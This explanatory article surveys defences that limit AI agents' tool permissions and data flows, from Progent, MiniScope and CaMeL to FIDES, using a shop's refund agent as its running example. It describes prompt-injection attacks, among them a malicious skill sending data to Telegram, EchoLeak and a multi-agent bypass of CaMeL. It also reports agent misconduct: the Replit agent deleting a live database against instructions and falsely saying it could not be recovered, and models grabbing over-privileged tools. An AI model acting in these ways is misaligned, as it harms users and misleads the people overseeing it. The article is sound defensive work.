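In Progent, a model writes a policy for each request, listing the tools that the agent may call and the arguments it may use. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that includes reading mail and posting. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the harness applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

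A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent can lose permissions automatically but can gain them only with approval. If a recent message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model proposes allowing it, the solver will detect that the proposal expands the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had to approve few of them.

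The protection in these results came from the policies that the model wrote, not from the solver. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the harness approve every expansion in the main experiments, so the solver never prevented one. Even the first policy, with no later updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. These tests used GPT-4o, which was easy to hijack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, which is still a worthwhile improvement.

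MiniScope doesn't rely on a model to decide which permissions a task needs. It uses the permissions that services already publish for OAuth, the standard by which people let one application act in another without giving it their password. Given the agent's plan, MiniScope looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers every call:

minimise Σ_v cost(v) × x_v

Here x_v is 1 if the set includes permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. MiniScope needs a solver because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any permissions that the agent doesn't already have, and checks each call against them. The agent never handles the user's real credentials.

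Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the permissions. The best commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and the open models in 20–34%. MiniScope's calculation added only 1–6% to the time for a task. They applied MiniScope to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, asked for permissions covering 50 operations when its functions required 32. It could change and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading. Those findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

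The calculation counts all operations as equally dangerous, so a permission to delete files could count as smaller than a permission to read them in ten different ways. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the calculation always has a single best answer. MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within a permission the user has granted, such as one that sends an email to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it prevents.

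*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) begins by identifying an agent's tools, because a company may not know what they are. The system reads the agent's code, then runs the agent in a controlled setting to see what each tool actually does. In tests on 500 agents with known tools, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that did not exist. By default, it labels tools that only read data as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

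At each step, if an agent requests only low-risk tools, AgenTRIM gives it access to all low-risk tools. If the agent requests only high-risk tools, it gets just those. If it requests both kinds, AgenTRIM delays the high-risk calls. A second model then checks each high-risk call against a summary of the task so far. This check is essential because the tool restrictions alone would not stop a hijacked agent that requests only the payment tool. The summary draws partly on the results of earlier tool calls, so an attacker might be able to influence the second model too.

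On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often with AgenTRIM than with the benchmark's built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. It also took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Betser and colleagues report that agents completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than with Progent, but this comparison is out of date because it uses Progent's results from an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' paper.

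*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a new kind of task. One skill, "deep-work", is supposed to keep a local record of the user's working hours, but its instructions also have the agent send that record to someone on Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and recent commands.

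To find unnecessary actions in a skill, SkillScope has an agent carry out a task with the skill, then repeats the task without the suspicious action. It flags the action if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. On 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53%. F1 combines the share of bad skills it found with the share of its warnings that were right. SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, almost one in ten.

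SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the extra actions happen only when the user asks for them. This reduced unnecessary or unauthorised actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every task in the evaluation. However, the new conditions are mostly sentences in the skill's instructions, and the agent's own model determines whether they apply. The method is therefore better suited to limiting mistakes by careless developers than to stopping determined attackers.

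| System | Who or what sets the limits | What stops a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | The people who write the tool contracts | The harness withholds the tool |
| Progent | A model, with approval for any expansion | A fixed check of each call's tool and arguments |
| MiniScope | The service's published permissions and the user | A fixed check of each call against the granted permissions |
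| AgenTRIM | Risk labels for the tools and a judging model | A filter, then the judge's decision |
| SkillScope | A model that compares runs with and without an action | Mainly the agent's model, following rewritten instructions |

The five teams measured different things, so their results can't be ranked. For a repetitive job such as handling a shop's refunds, a short handwritten list of permitted tools is probably better than any system in which a model writes the rules, because the shop has to write the list only once. Progent's approach makes more sense for a general assistant that could be asked to do almost anything.

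### How removed capabilities come back

Removing specific tools may do little to limit an agent that keeps a general-purpose one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes tests with a programming agent that has four tools, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running shell commands. Without the writing and editing tools, the agent could still write and edit files from the shell.

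*Authority Is Not a String* sets a ceiling on what the agent may do during the whole task, before the agent reads any of the project's files. The harness checks each shell command against the ceiling, and if the agent delegates work to another agent, the same ceiling limits the second agent's authority. That seems sensible for programming, where an agent can hardly work without a shell. But it requires the harness to understand what a command will do, and a harmless-looking command may start a script that does something else. The refund agent doesn't need a shell, so the shop shouldn't give it one.

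A web browser causes the same problem. If the refund agent can open the payment company's website while someone is logged in, it can do whatever that person can do there, whichever payment tools the harness has removed. Some agents also have built-in tools that bypass outside checks. Progent is easy to set up as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but Shi and colleagues warn that it can't control built-in tools that way. To cover those, developers have to add Progent to the agent's own code.

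Permissions also tend to build up over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is the quickest way to start. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add permission to make changes, usually more than the agent needs, and nobody reviews the role again. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from limiting how long a permission lasts. An agent can pass every check when it uses a permission and still keep that permission long after it last needed it.

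MiniScope's "Always allow" button has this effect. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests from a user who always pressed it. After the user answered a few questions at the beginning, the agent had every permission it would ever ask for. MiniScope still calculated the smallest addition for each new task, but there was nothing left to add. Its "Allow this session" option avoids the problem because the permission expires when the conversation ends. Microsoft recommends the same for any extra authority an agent needs temporarily, and warns that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

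Removing too many tools can block actions the task needs, and it can also take away a tool that was there for safety. Betser and colleagues tested the second problem with three rules, each requiring an agent to use a particular safety tool alongside another tool. When the safety tools were missing, an ordinary agent carried on without them and broke the rule every time. AgenTRIM blocked the tools that depended on them.

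The refund agent needs access to payment records, even though they are sensitive, because without them it couldn't tell whether the shop had already refunded an order. Testing new limits before enforcing them can catch mistakes like removing this access. AWS's system has a mode that only logs which calls it would have blocked. The shop could run the agent in this mode for a week and check whether any of those calls were needed for a genuine refund.

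### The refund plan with less in it

Before dropping step 6, which deletes the handled emails, the shop should check whether the step had a second purpose. If the agent treats every email in the folder as a new claim, deleting the handled ones kept it from paying the same claim again the following week. The harness can prevent repeat payments instead by keeping its own list of the messages it has already given to the agent. This requires no new permission, and the original emails remain available if someone disputes a refund. The shop's mail system can clear out old mail on a schedule if the shop wants that.

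The agent still needs to read refund emails and reply to customers, but it doesn't need to forward messages, open other folders, change the mailbox settings or create rules that redirect incoming mail. Redirection rules would be especially useful to an attacker because they keep working after the agent has finished. The harness should stop offering the unneeded functions, and permissions for them should be removed from the mail login as far as the service allows.

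In the payment system, the agent needs to look up the payment for an order and refund it. The shop can remove functions for paying new recipients, transferring money between accounts, changing bank details and exporting payment records. If the payment company offers a credential that permits only lookups and refunds, the agent should use it, and the credential should expire after each weekly run. The harness can also withhold the refund function until the order system confirms that the customer is owed money.

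After these changes, a fraudulent email can no longer get the agent to delete evidence, set up a redirection rule or pay a stranger through the transfer function. It could still lead to a refund for the wrong amount or a misleading reply to a customer. The agent also needs the order lookup to process claims, and for now the lookup uses a tool that can change or delete anything in the live database.

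## Replacing a tool with a safer one

The refund agent has to look up orders, so the shop can't remove that step, but it can replace the tool. The agent only needs the price, date and status of one order at a time, and a far less powerful tool could supply those.

Blocking the lookup would also prevent damage, but then no customer would get a refund. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party skills, treats finishing the job by a safe route and warning the user as the best response. It classifies abandoning the job as too cautious when a safe route exists, but reasonable when the user has to confirm the step.

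### Six kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Example | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow tool for a general one | A tool that looks up one order by its number, instead of one that runs any SQL command | Answers to questions that nobody planned for, such as how many orders arrived late |
| Read-only access for read-write access | A login that can view a calendar but not change it | The ability to correct errors it finds |
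| A draft for a sent message | An email saved in the drafts folder | Speed, because a person has to send it |
| A trial run for a real one | A list of the files that a clean-up would delete | Any real effect, and the files may change before the real run |
| A copy for the production system | A test database with invented customers | Current data, and problems that only real data would reveal |
| Reversible deletion for permanent deletion | A bin that keeps files for 30 days | Immediate storage space, and quick erasure when a customer requests it |

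An agent with a narrow tool or a read-only login can often finish the job without anyone's help. If it can only draft emails, somebody has to read and send each one, so replacing the shop's 200 weekly emails with drafts would create 200 approvals a week. Drafts are therefore better for messages that are rare or important.

Drafting also carries some risk. Two people independently rated the tools in Iyer and Babu's experiment, and they disagreed about whether creating a draft was low-risk or medium-risk. The higher rating applied when they disagreed, so drafting was rated medium-risk. Sending an email was rated high-risk.

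Giving the agent a copy of a database protects the original from changes, but it doesn't protect customers' privacy if the copy contains their real details. The shop should fill a test database with invented customers where it can.

### Why the model should not make the choice

The shop could offer the agent both the old tool and its replacement and trust the model to pick the safer one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, education and databases. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which can complete the task alone. Two AI models and human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because using a powerful tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job.

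The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as an unavailable service, but a second call works. The powerful tools always work the first time. The agent has five turns and fails the benchmark if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forces an enrolment without the usual checks. The student had met all the requirements, so the result was correct, but the same tool would have enrolled a student who hadn't.

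Of the eleven models in the main test, six used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The agents were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and less likely to choose tools that affected more people or records than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, had a rate of 45.7% in scenarios about skipping checks and 13.1% in those about affecting too many people or records. An organisation might therefore start by replacing any tool that bypasses its normal procedures.

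Agents turned to powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, because they also ran the scenarios without errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when there were no errors, and used one too early in 56.6% when there were.

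The benchmark also misses many cases in which an agent uses a powerful tool unnecessarily. If the agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, the benchmark doesn't count this as a failure, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too when they reran all 544 scenarios in October 2026. The last column of the table shows the results when they also told the agent to use the least powerful tool and labelled each tool with its level of power.

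| Model | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Used at any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful in the first column, but it nearly always ended up using a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without the extra instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but it leaves tasks unfinished that a simple retry would have completed.

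### Training and instructions

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily make it careful with powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks. On a test of harmful requests, AgentAlign cut Ministral-8B's harm score from 67.4% to 10.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But Ministral's rate of using powerful tools too early fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

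*TAP* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to avoid rare but serious harm, suggests a possible explanation. Suppose an agent can either act immediately or take a precaution that costs δ. If it acts immediately, there is a probability p of harm that costs Δ. Training that maximises the average reward favours the precaution only if

δ ≤ pΔ

If harm costs 50 points and happens once in 100 tasks, the average loss is half a point. A precaution that costs one point isn't worthwhile on average, so the training favours acting immediately. But a user who particularly wants to avoid large losses would accept a precaution costing up to

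ℓ = (1/κ) × ln(1 − p + p × e^(κΔ))

where κ measures how strongly the user wants to avoid them. With κ = 0.1, this comes to about nine points. The model and the user therefore disagree about any precaution that costs between half a point and nine points.

When the request itself is harmful, p is 1 and both formulas give Δ. Training a model to refuse such requests therefore doesn't address the disagreement over rare harm. Choosing a weaker tool is a precaution against rare harm, since the powerful tool usually does no damage.

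Instructions help more than refusal training, but not enough. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer tools with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same permission level before moving up. The agents used powerful tools less often, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. When Parkinson and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B the same instruction, it used a powerful tool at some point in 53.5% of scenarios, down from 77.2%.

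Labels alone had less effect. Parkinson and colleagues marked each tool as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. With these labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early about half as often, but it still used one in 73.0% of scenarios. In most models, the labels mainly led the agent to try all the ordinary tools first. Labels are easy to add, but an organisation has to write them itself or get them from someone it trusts, because a model can also follow a wrong label.

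Training specifically for this purpose produced a larger improvement. Yang and colleagues first showed small models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised them for using powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to 27.0%, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering reached 18.9%. The models kept at least 95% of their scores on general ability tests.

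However, the training scenarios followed the same pattern as the test, with ordinary tools that failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned to expect this. The training also gave a small reward for using a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones, so it didn't fully discourage the behaviour that the benchmark misses.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) scored each action on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reading secrets and contacting outside services, and penalised only authority the task didn't require. The model they trained, Qwen3.5-4B, completed 98.5% of test attempts safely, up from 64.4% before training. But this was the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, it reached 97.6%, while the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu conclude that training doesn't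 replace permission checks or sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach.

*FORTIS* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models newer than those in ToolPrivBench choose better. Its tools for email, online shopping and files have five levels of power. The stronger tools can often do a weaker tool's job with fewer inputs, which makes them easier to call. Tu and Tu report that the ten models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often used more authority than they needed. The models made more errors when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience, as is common in everyday use.

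Removing the powerful tool is therefore safer than relying on the model to avoid it. This matters most when the replacement is unreliable, because errors are the usual reason an agent goes back to the old tool.

### Choosing a route by cost and risk

The harness can also choose between tools by comparing the routes that lead to the goal. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the method that hides tools until a task needs them, gives each route π a score:

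score(π) = Σ c_i + λ × Σ risk(ρ_i)

Here c_i is the cost of each step, which Iyer and Babu set at 1, and risk(ρ_i) is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. λ sets how much risk counts relative to cost. The harness picks the route with the lowest score.

Suppose the refund agent can find an order in two ways. It can use three low-risk tools, one to find the customer, one to list the customer's orders and one to open the right order. Or it can run a single SQL command with the high-risk tool. The scores are:

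- three low-risk steps: 3 + λ × 0 = 3
- one high-risk step: 1 + λ × 4 = 1 + 4λ

If λ is 0, the SQL command wins because it is shorter. The two routes tie when λ is 0.5, and the three-step route wins above that. At Iyer and Babu's default setting of 2, the SQL command scores 9 and clearly loses. More generally, a route with only low-risk steps beats a shorter route with one high-risk step when λ exceeds the difference in length divided by 4. If the safe route is five steps longer, λ must exceed 1.25.

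The formula can give bad results when the safer route has several medium-risk steps. Suppose an agent has to clear out four folders. It could move them to an archive one at a time, which takes four medium-risk steps and scores 4 + 4λ. Or it could permanently delete all four with one high-risk command, which scores 1 + 4λ. Deletion has the lower score whatever the value of λ, so it would be chosen. A company could fix this by giving high-risk tools a much larger number than 4, or by removing the permanent deletion tool.

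For a job that repeats every week, the shop can compare the routes once and remove the worse one without calculating scores. The formula is more useful for a general assistant with hundreds of tools, where nobody can compare every route in advance, but someone still has to rate the tools correctly.

### The deletion of a production database at Replit

Replit is a service where people describe an app and an AI agent builds it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the live database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, repeating this eleven times in capital letters, but it ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results.

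The agent could delete live data because Replit kept it in the same database as development data. SaaStr's team had assumed the two were separate. If they had been, the same commands would have deleted only test data, whether or not the agent followed Lemkin's instructions.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature as covering database changes. A reversible tool is less useful if nobody knows it is reversible, so the people responsible for an agent should test the recovery procedure themselves rather than ask the agent about it.

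Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post embedded in NDTV's report. He wrote that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also introduced a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without it making any. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze on code changes.

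Replit's current documentation describes several of the replacements in the table above:

- **A copy for the production system:** The agent builds and tests the app with a development database and cannot modify the production database.
- **Read-only access:** The agent can look at live data for most apps through a read-only copy, which may lag slightly behind the original.
- **A trial run:** Before publishing an update, the user can test it on a temporary copy of the production environment.
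- **Reversible deletion:** If a user removes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it within seven days.

Replit also saves the contents of the database at each checkpoint, along with the code and settings, so a user can restore them together. However, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own work.

These measures would very probably have prevented the deletion in July 2025, but the agent can still affect production data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies the same change to the production database. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. But if the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the new name, Replit treats the old table as unwanted and drops its data. The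 protection therefore still partly depends on the user reading the warning.

The separation also removed functions that some users wanted. In a forum thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, an experienced developer wanted to change a field's type and convert the existing live data to match, but couldn't find a way. In another thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user understood the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Someone suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would give the agent access to the live data again. People are likely to find workarounds like this if a replacement makes ordinary work much harder, so it is worth asking them what they use the old tool for before removing it.

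### Two replacements in the refund plan

For step 2, the shop can replace the SQL tool with a fixed order lookup. A developer writes the query once, and the agent supplies only an order number. The tool returns the items, price, delivery date and status. The tool's database login can only read orders, so a mistake in the query couldn't damage the database.

The lookup should also check that the order belongs to the person who sent the email. Otherwise, a stranger could send someone else's order number and learn from the reply what that person bought.

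Some customers won't know their order number. The SQL tool could have found the order from a name and a rough date, but the new tool can't. The shop could add a second narrow tool that lists recent orders for the sender's email address, or the agent could ask the customer for the number.

If the lookup uses a read-only copy of the database, it might miss very recent changes. For example, the copy might still show an order as unrefunded a minute after a member of staff refunded it. The agent should therefore check the payment company's live records before it issues a refund.

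For step 5, the shop can replace the general email tool with one that only sends template replies. The agent chooses a template, such as "refund paid", "refund refused" or "more information needed". The harness fills in the order number and amount from the shop's records and sends the reply to the address the claim came from. It should ignore any separate reply-to address in the message, because the sender can set that to anything.

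The agent now can't choose the recipient or write its own text, so a fraudulent email can't make it send payment records to a stranger. It could still choose the wrong template and tell a customer that the shop had refused a valid claim. Some customers will ask questions that no template answers. For those, the agent can save a draft for staff to finish, which shouldn't take long if there are only a few each week.

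The shop can also narrow the refund tool so that the agent supplies the order number and the items to refund instead of an amount. The tool would calculate the sum from the order and return it to the original payment method. This prevents the agent from refunding more than the customer paid, but the agent could still approve a false claim.

These changes reduce the risk rating for step 2 from high to low. Step 5 falls from high to medium, because the shop knows in advance what the emails can contain and can correct a wrong one with a second message. Step 4 is still high-risk.

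The shop then needs to remove the SQL tool and the general email tool from the agent's list, withdraw their logins, and check any tool the agent adds later. It shouldn't keep the old tools as a backup. If the order lookup returns a temporary error, the harness can retry it a few times and, if it still fails, leave the claim for staff.

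## Limiting where each class of data may go

Each of the refund agent's remaining tools is fairly safe by itself, but the agent can still copy bank details from a payment record into the channel that the shop shares with a contractor. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary access control misses this kind of leak because it checks one request at a time. To stop the leak, the harness has to restrict what the agent may send based on what the agent has already read.

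In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search a company's emails and files, could leak data in a similar way. An outsider could exploit the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put internal information into a web address. The employee's browser would then load the address automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had not affected any customers.

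### Labels and the rule for combining them

Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, is designed for this problem. The harness attaches labels to each piece of data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a secrecy label, which records who may read the data, and a trust label, which records whether an attacker could have written or changed it.

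The simplest secrecy labels are "public" and "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful. When the agent uses two pieces of data, x and y, to produce a third, z, the harness works out the new labels like this:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The result therefore takes the strictest label of its inputs. The harness then applies two rules:

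- **Sending:** A tool may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.
- **Acting:** A tool may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. A stricter version requires the tool's inputs to be trusted too.

If the harness enforces only the sending rule, an injected instruction can still misdirect the agent, but the agent can't send data to anyone who isn't cleared to read it. If the harness enforces only the acting rule, the agent can send secret data to an outsider, but only when no untrusted text influenced the decision, so the user probably intended it. The acting rule is needed because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) puts it, "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". For example, a fraudulent payment may contain no secrets, in which case the sending rule wouldn't block it.

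Suppose a customer called Ana claims a refund, and the shop labels her data as follows:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's email | Ana, support staff, finance staff | No |
| Ana's order | Ana, support staff, finance staff | Yes |
| Ana's payment record | Finance staff | Yes |

The agent uses all three to write a line for the weekly summary. Only the finance staff appear in all three lists, so only they may read the line. The line is also untrusted, because the email is. The channel also includes the support staff and the contractor, so the harness blocks the post. It would do so even if the line contained no bank details, because it tracks where the text came from and doesn't check its content.

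The harness allows a reply to Ana that draws only on her email and her order, because she is a permitted reader of both. If the shop had forgotten to list customers as readers of their own orders, the harness would block every reply.

The acting rule causes more trouble, because a harness that enforced it strictly would block every refund. Whether Ana gets a refund depends on her email, which is untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this problem in different ways.

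### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that carries out the whole task. The planning model never sees what the tools return. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness runs the program and passes text to the quarantined model wherever the program requires it.

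For the refund job, the program might do the following for each email:

1. Ask the quarantined model for the order number and the reason for the claim.
2. Look up the order and check whether the customer has already had a refund.
3. If the claim meets the shop's conditions, pay the refund and send the "refund paid" template.
4. Otherwise, send the "refund refused" template.

As with any fixed plan, an email can affect whether the program follows step 3 or step 4 but can't add a step.

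CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it. The harness updates these records as the program runs and checks them against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy might stop the email tool from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The policies are necessary because an agent can follow a sound plan and still act on bad data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The invoice has no hidden instruction, and the agent pays it exactly as planned. A CaMeL policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang note that such policies can express more than simple labels, but the protection then depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

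Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers had switched off all the data policies, so this improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

They also found an attack that gets past these limits. In their example, a user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treat the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from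 its user. The messaging agent's planning model reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the attacker.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and no attacks succeeded against it. The agents completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models. A company that divides a job among several agents therefore needs to ensure that labels stay with the data whenever one agent passes it to another.

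CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL took much longer than defences based on prompts or filters, and noted that CaMeL's programs are typically longer than ordinary tool requests. A more basic limitation is that some tasks require changing the plan after seeing the data, which CaMeL's planning model can't do.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time. The harness keeps a label for the model's context, which is everything the model has seen so far. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the harness stores the data and shows the model only a variable name, such as "#read_emails_0#". The model can pass this name to another tool, and the harness fills in the real content when it makes the call.

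If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect it. But inspecting an email makes the context untrusted, and the harness then blocks consequential actions. The alternative is to have a quarantined model answer a question about the email, with the harness limiting the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues show how an agent could check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to a calendar:

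1. The agent reads the emails, and the harness hides them in a variable.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, allowing only "yes" or "no".
3. The agent inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", the agent asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The harness hides these in another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

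The planning model receives only a "yes" or a "no", which cannot carry an injected instruction. FIDES includes the form of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" while rejecting untrusted free text. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer or put a false meeting in the calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. AgentDojo's tool filter let through 20. When the harness enforced the policies, no attacks succeeded against either. These figures exclude some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful but that the researchers checked by hand and judged to have failed.

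The checks stopped the attacks, and FIDES let the agent do more work while the checks were on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

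With the checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel because the policies let many travel tools use untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent doubled to 16 points.

Some of the remaining failures occurred because the acting rule worked as intended. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule is meant to prevent. A company can expect the agent to complete far fewer such tasks, whichever model it uses.

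These tests are now less convincing evidence of protection than they were in 2025. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because leading models resisted the benchmark's attacks without any defence. The checks are still needed because an attacker can write new text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found ways past 12 defences that only make attacks less likely.

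FIDES tracks data as it moves from one tool to another, but it doesn't track what an observer could infer from the agent's choices, a gap its designers accepted. If the refund agent emailed only customers whose payment records showed a dispute, anyone who saw the list of recipients would learn who had a dispute, even if the emails were blank. To prevent this completely, the harness would have to block almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

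### When labels spread too far

A label can become stricter as the agent works, but never looser. After the refund agent reads one payment record, everything it writes may be restricted to the finance staff, including text unrelated to the record. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for cases where a result picks up labels from inputs that did not affect it.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, shows that strict labels can stop an agent from completing many tasks. Its planning model writes a complete plan, and the harness follows the labels through every step before running the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the harness rejects it and ends the task. The model doesn't get another try, because it might keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the plan passes. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when the researchers switched on the label checks.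 It fell mainly because the harness rejected plans that used untrusted tool results in actions that required trusted data.

SPA does help agents with a long memory, because it stores the label with the data. If an agent saves a fraudulent invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday, many systems will have lost the record that the account number came from a stranger. When Girrens and Wang tested SPA on tasks that ran over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

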